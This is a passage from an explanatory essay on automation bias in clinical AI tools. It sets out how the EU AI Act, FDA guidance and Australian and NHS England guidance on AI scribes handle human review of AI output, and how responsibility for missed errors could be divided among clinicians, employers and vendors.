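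For now, it is probably safest to use a checker in addition to the doctor's own reading, and to audit the notes it doesn't flag. If those audits show that the doctor almost never finds anything the checker missed, it becomes hard to justify having the doctor read unflagged notes.

### What laws and guidance require

Regulators know about automation bias, and they mostly respond by requiring that somebody be able to check the tool's output, without addressing whether that person has time to do so.

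*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission with amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. When software identifies people from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must confirm a match, with some exceptions, but the article sets no minimum number of checkers for any other use, including scans and prescriptions.

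These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lists medical devices in the second group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened the duty on AI training, requiring organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure it.

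*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires a hospital that uses high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and "necessary support". A nurse with eight patients could argue that support includes enough time, but the article doesn't define the word and leaves employers free to organise their own resources. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the act for dividing responsibility unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. It also argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce.

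In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued nonbinding guidance on 29 January 2026 that mainly explains which decision support software it regulates as a medical device. Software can be excluded from regulation if it meets four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for the review.

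The FDA therefore treats lack of time as a reason to regulate the software, but doesn't require hospitals to provide the time. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations. It states this more firmly than the evidence supports, since experiments on time pressure have given conflicting results. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note on the version issued three weeks earlier, points out that the FDA had not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The rule also depends on what the software is for, not on how busy its user is. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of software that can escape regulation, even though a doctor running an hour late may have only seconds for each one.

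The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) warns that clinicians using AI scribes are susceptible to automation bias. It says they should review every output for invented, missing and oversimplified content, ideally as soon as the consultation ends. It also recommends that they note what the scribe does well and badly and discuss this with colleagues.

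The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve outputs before any further action. It also calls for training, ongoing audits of clinical documentation, and monitoring data that the organisation collects independently of the manufacturer. These audits measure whether the notes are accurate, but auditors also need to keep the drafts to measure what share of errors users catch. NHS England published a third version on 29 July 2026.

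The second version treated scribes that summarise conversations as likely medical devices. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, a letter of the same date as the third version, reports new guidance under which scribes are not medical devices if they are intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. As with the FDA's criterion, the software is regulated more lightly partly because a clinician reviews its output.

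None of these texts appears to set a number of staff, a minimum review time or a catch rate for clinical tools. A minimum review time is hard to set well because one that suits a one-line reply would be far too short for a complicated discharge summary, and staff could meet a one-minute rule by leaving each note open for a minute without reading it. A measured catch rate would be a better requirement because each hospital could choose how to reach it. Regulators would first have to agree on what counts as an error, and the audits of AI scribes show that reasonable definitions can differ widely.

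### Who answers for a missed error

The Australian Commission leaves clinicians responsible for the accuracy of AI-drafted records. There is a good argument for this, since the doctor was in the room, knows the patient and is the last person who can stop an error. Doctors would also have less reason to read a note if signing it carried no responsibility. Bala likewise holds doctors responsible for the notes they sign, but also blames schedules that leave no time for review.

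The objection is that the doctor controls only part of the result. The employer decides how many notes there are and how much time the doctor gets for them. The vendor largely determines how often the drafts are wrong and how many clicks it takes to check a line. The doctor therefore has some influence over the catch rate in the missed-error formula, but almost none over the other two terms. A doctor who signs the wrong penicillin line at the end of a list of twenty-two notes has made a mistake, but did not choose the length of the list.

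Professional responsibility and legal liability can also fall on different people. NHS England warns in the second version of its guidance that NHS organisations may be liable for claims involving AI, because some duties of care to patients can't be delegated. If the party that would normally pay, such as the supplier, doesn't have enough cover, liability may fall on the hospital trust. There is little case law, and NHS England advises organisations to set out each party's responsibilities in their contracts. Gitau considers it unresolved whether blame belongs with the clinician who accepted a recommendation too readily, the developer of an overconfident model or the institution that introduced the model without safeguards.

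Uncertainty about who is responsible may itself affect checking. Modi argues that it can make following the AI feel safer than departing from it, especially if departures trigger a review. Clinicians may then accept advice they doubt because they can defend having followed it. Doctors who are told they are responsible for everything could instead rewrite every draft to protect themselves and lose the time the scribe was meant to save.

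It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls: the clinician for reading the note, the employer for allowing enough time and auditing the results, and the vendor for the error rate and the review screen. Dividing responsibility this way after an injury would require evidence of how long the doctor's list was, how long the note was open and what the screen showed. Article 26 will require hospitals to keep the logs that high-risk systems generate, where the hospital controls them, but the general minimum is only six months. The logs may be deleted before an error causes harm, since a patient whose record wrongly lists penicillin as safe may not need an antibiotic until much later.
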